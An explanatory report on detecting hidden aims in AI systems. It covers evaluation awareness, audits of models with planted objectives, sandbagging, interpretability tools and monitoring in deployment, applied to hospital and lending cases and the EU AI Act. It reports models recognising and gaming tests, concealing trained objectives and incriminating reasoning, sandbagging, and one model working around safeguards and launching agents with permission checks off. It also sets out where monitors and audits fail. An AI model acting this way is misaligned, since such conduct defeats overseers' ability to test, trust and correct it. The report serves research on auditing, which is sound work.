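In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a real person with an actual problem. They used the answers to score how much each transcript looked like a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would score the test higher about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

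These figures show how well models recognise tests when asked directly. During a task, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may behave the same either way. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models act on what they recognise, but they cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to test awareness. Test awareness therefore affects behaviour in at least some models.

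Developers report similar findings in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic found "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", or recognising tests, in Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates significant and adds that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Counting such mentions gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models without extended reasoning mentioned being in a test less than 1% of the time, although nothing in their behaviour suggested that they were unaware of it.

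OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. OpenAI tracks how often the model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It also looks for more serious cases, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result.

The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that Astra reasoned about its grading in half of the runs of one prominent test. The test included a tempting shortcut, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took most of the time and Astra never tried to take. Awareness of the test may explain part of that improvement, though the essay doesn't establish that it does. OpenAI also has evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour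 as Sol. Because these tasks came from real work, they probably look less like tests.

One response is to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from. Their measure of how hard the tests were to tell apart from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests don't seem to have concealed much cheating.

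A hospital could do something similar by putting its test cases in the same record format as real patients, giving the model the same instructions, and mixing the cases into the ordinary workload. A list of treatments with round-number risks measures a value weight better, but a model could easily recognise it as a test. The hospital can use both methods and check whether the results agree.

### Audits with a planted aim

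An alignment audit is a structured search for aims that a system has but does not state. To test whether such audits work, researchers need a system whose hidden aim they already know, so they put the aim there themselves.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, whether or not this helped the user, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). These three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Marks and colleagues also analysed eight auditing techniques, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

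Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Bricken and colleagues had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

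*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Several of the behaviours would matter in decision support. One model promoted itself when summarising information, one deferred to users who were wrong, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked for one particular company. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. The agent succeeded if any of the ten was right:

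| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Software that generates many varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Software that generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Success also varied widely with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The average fell to 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. With that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

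The agent sometimes failed even when it already had the evidence. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A hospital auditor could make the same mistake by noticing that a program often recommends treatment A and attributing this to caution, when the cause is a preference for A's manufacturer.

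### False alarms

The success rates in *AuditBench* don't measure false alarms, because an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. False alarms are a danger, since the tool meant to promote honesty often made models report faults they didn't have. A hospital needs to know how often an audit would report a hidden aim in a program that has none.

For example, suppose 50 programs in every 1,000 have a hidden aim, and an audit wrongly accuses 10% of the others. The first row below uses the best detection rate from *AuditBench*, and the second uses the average for the hardest models:

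| Detection rate | Aims found | Aims missed | False alarms | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 29 | 21 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 22% | 11 | 39 | 95 | 4.4% |

Before the audit, the chance that the system had a hidden aim was 5%. A clean audit halves that chance if the detection rate is 58%, but hardly changes it at the lower rate. Even at the higher rate, fewer than a quarter of accusations are correct, so a hospital would need to confirm an accusation before acting on it.

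Another of Bricken and colleagues' agents comes closer to addressing both kinds of error. It builds a test for a behaviour that someone has already named, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This would help a hospital that already suspects favouritism towards one drug company, but it is less useful to one that doesn't know what to look for.

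### What a model's internals add

A language model produces long lists of numbers at every layer as it processes text, and researchers search these numbers for patterns that correspond to a concept or influence the output. Such patterns may reveal something the model never writes. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its internals showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading that reasoning.

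So far, examining internals has helped only modestly. In *AuditBench*, tools for doing this raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from examples. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools.

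Tools that examine a model's internals can suggest what to ask it about. Ordinary chat revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that breaks the model's internal numbers down into recognisable topics, an investigating agent noticed activity related to AI governance, asked the model about it, and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. Software that generated varied prompts revealed it in 15 of 16.

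A loan decision more closely resembles the task in *Pando*, where Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no about a case described by ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and others confidently cited facts they didn't use. An AI auditor saw ten cases with a model's answers and tried to predict that model's answers to new cases.

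When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining internals. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the output improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think this is because those methods mainly reveal which facts the model has represented, not which ones determine its answer. For example, a lending model's internals will contain the applicant's postcode because it is on the form, so an auditor who finds it there still has to show that changing it changes the decision.

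### From planted aims to aims that arise by themselves

Planted aims may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually plant an aim with brief additional training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and recognisable part of the model. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training may leave no such trace. The auditors also know there is something to find, whereas a hospital's auditor would have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether anything is there.

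Planted aims can be harder to find in another respect, because the researchers train the models to conceal them. Sycophancy arises in training without anyone planting it, and simple tests can reveal it. Bricken and colleagues' agents also found unplanned behaviours in real Claude models, so the methods carry over to some extent. But nobody has a complete list of these behaviours, so nobody knows what fraction the agents found.

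Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is particularly hard to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging. The game had one team of auditors and ten models, which Taylor and colleagues consider too few to estimate detection rates. Some techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the auditors knew which models were sandbagging.

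Automated audits may also lack independence. *AuditBench* used a Claude model as its investigator, and developers often use their own models to assess new ones. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement among assessors from the same family as the model they assess may only reflect shared assumptions. A hospital could reduce this risk by using auditors built on models from more than one company.

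### Evidence from use

A program can't treat all real use as a test without behaving well all the time. Real use also provides far more cases than any test, so rare behaviour is much more likely to show up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored in its internal work, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safeguard or a faulty permission check, or started other agents with permission checks off. A test with 300 cases has only a 3% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

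Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and had no independent goal. But this kind of monitoring can find only what the monitor recognises. For example, a monitor that looks for broken rules would miss a program that steadily favours treatment A, because each recommendation is medically reasonable. Anthropic also reports weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

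A hospital could look for that kind of favouritism in its records of when doctors overrule the program. If the program weighs side effects at 0.2 and most patients weigh them at around 0.6, disagreements about values should occur mainly when the switching weight lies between those figures. A log might look like this:

| Switching weight of the two treatments | How often doctors overrule the program |
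|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 25% |
| Above 0.6 | 3% |

If doctors overruled the program because they doubted its facts, they would probably do so across the whole range. Their overrulings are concentrated in the middle, which suggests that their values differ from the program's. The lower edge of that concentration gives a rough estimate of the program's weight.

The log should also record who overruled the program and in which direction. If doctors usually change A to B after talking to the patient, while managers usually change B to A, the managers may be trying to keep the hospital's death rate low. A log with few overrides is harder to interpret, because doctors who have stopped checking leave the same record as doctors who agree. The hospital can tell the two groups apart by asking doctors, in a random sample of cases, to record their own choice before seeing the program's.

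Outcomes provide a more direct test if the hospital asks each patient for her value weight before anyone makes a recommendation, because it can then score what happened by her own standard. But single outcomes depend heavily on luck. A patient with a weight of 0.6 loses 0.05 on average by getting A instead of B. A study would need about 1,200 such patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming that nobody suffers both harms. If the program changed the treatment of only one patient in ten, the average difference would shrink to 0.005 and the study would need about 100 times as many patients.

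Scoring each choice by its expected loss avoids most of this noise. The risk estimates should come from outside the program, because any bias towards A could come from the program's own estimates.

The most specific evidence about a deployer's influence comes from changing only what the deployer stands to gain. The experiments with sponsored flights and drug advertisements used artificial cases, but an auditor can also run real cases twice, keeping the medical or financial facts the same and changing the payment to the hospital or bank. This works only if the system's input includes the payment. If the system learned a preference in training, changing the input may have no effect. The auditor then has to compare recommendations for similar cases before and after a real change, such as the end of a contract with a drug company, and allow time for the supplier to update the model.

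### A study of a lending system

TANGO's lending trial involves both loan officers and applicants, so it would be a natural setting for a study that combines these measures. Suppose a bank offers two ways to borrow £10,000:

| Loan | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | £310 | £1,160 |
| Five years | £200 | £2,000 |

The longer loan costs £840 more in interest and lowers the monthly payment by £110. It suits an applicant who would pay more than about £7.60 in extra interest for each £1 off her monthly payment (840 ÷ 110). An applicant who would pay only £5 for each £1 values the £110 reduction at £550, so the longer loan would leave her £290 worse off by her own standard.

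The study would include only applicants who qualify for both loans and agree to take part, and would proceed as follows:

1. Before receiving any advice, each applicant chooses between several pairs of loans. These choices show how much she would pay for lower monthly payments. To check that her answers are stable, the researchers present each pair in both orders.
2. The researchers randomly assign her to one of three groups. In one, a loan officer advises her alone. In another, the officer also sees the system's recommendation, with the system set up as the bank normally uses it. In the last, the system receives the value that the applicant stated.
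3. Officers who use the system record their own recommendation first, then the final one, with a reason for any change.
4. The researchers also run each application through the normal version of the system twice more, once with no changes and once with the bank's profit on the longer loan raised by £300. Neither the officer nor the applicant sees these results.

Repeating each application with no changes shows how often the recommendation varies by chance. Suppose that in 2,000 applications, raising the bank's profit changes 120 recommendations, 100 to the longer loan and 20 to the shorter one. If profit had no influence, about 60 would change in each direction, give or take 11. A split of 100 to 20 would therefore be strong evidence that the system serves the bank at the applicant's expense. This would count against alignment even if the system predicted defaults perfectly.

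The other main measure is the average amount that applicants lose by their own standard. If they lose more when the officer uses the normal system than when the officer works alone, that also counts against alignment. If applicants do much better with the version that receives their stated values, the normal version was probably applying the wrong values. If they do equally badly with both versions, the cause may be poor estimates or officers who ignore the recommendation. The researchers should decide before the study how large a difference would count, so that the bank can't dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

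A good result would show only that this version of the system doesn't respond to this kind of profit in these applications. The system could still favour the bank in other ways, such as by encouraging applicants to borrow more than they need. A clinical version of the test could replace the two loans with treatments A and B, and the bank's profit with the payment the hospital receives for each treatment.

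### What the law requires

Banks in the EU will soon have to keep some of the records that such a study needs. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires their designers to make effective human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system in use, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

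For credit scoring, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26. The postponement doesn't affect some separate transparency duties, including those for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

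None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems explicitly requires evidence about a system's aims. The Act requires suitable accuracy, checks for bias in the data, and a statement of the system's intended purpose. The supplier writes that statement, and the purpose it gives may differ from what the system has learned to favour. Banks that use credit scoring must also assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. Someone who receives an adverse decision can often ask what role the system played and what the main reasons were, but an explanation of one refusal wouldn't show whether the system favours profitable loans in general.

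The duty to manage risks comes closest. Suppliers have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator could argue that a hidden preference for the deployer is such a risk. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale dangers, which can include testing for deception. Those evaluations happen before a bank configures the model, so they can't reveal what the bank has added.

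The logs can help an auditor reconstruct what the system recommended, but the Act doesn't require the bank to record what the applicant wanted or how much the bank earned from each option. A bank could therefore meet the accuracy, fairness and oversight requirements with a system that recommends the longer loan whenever that earns the bank more.
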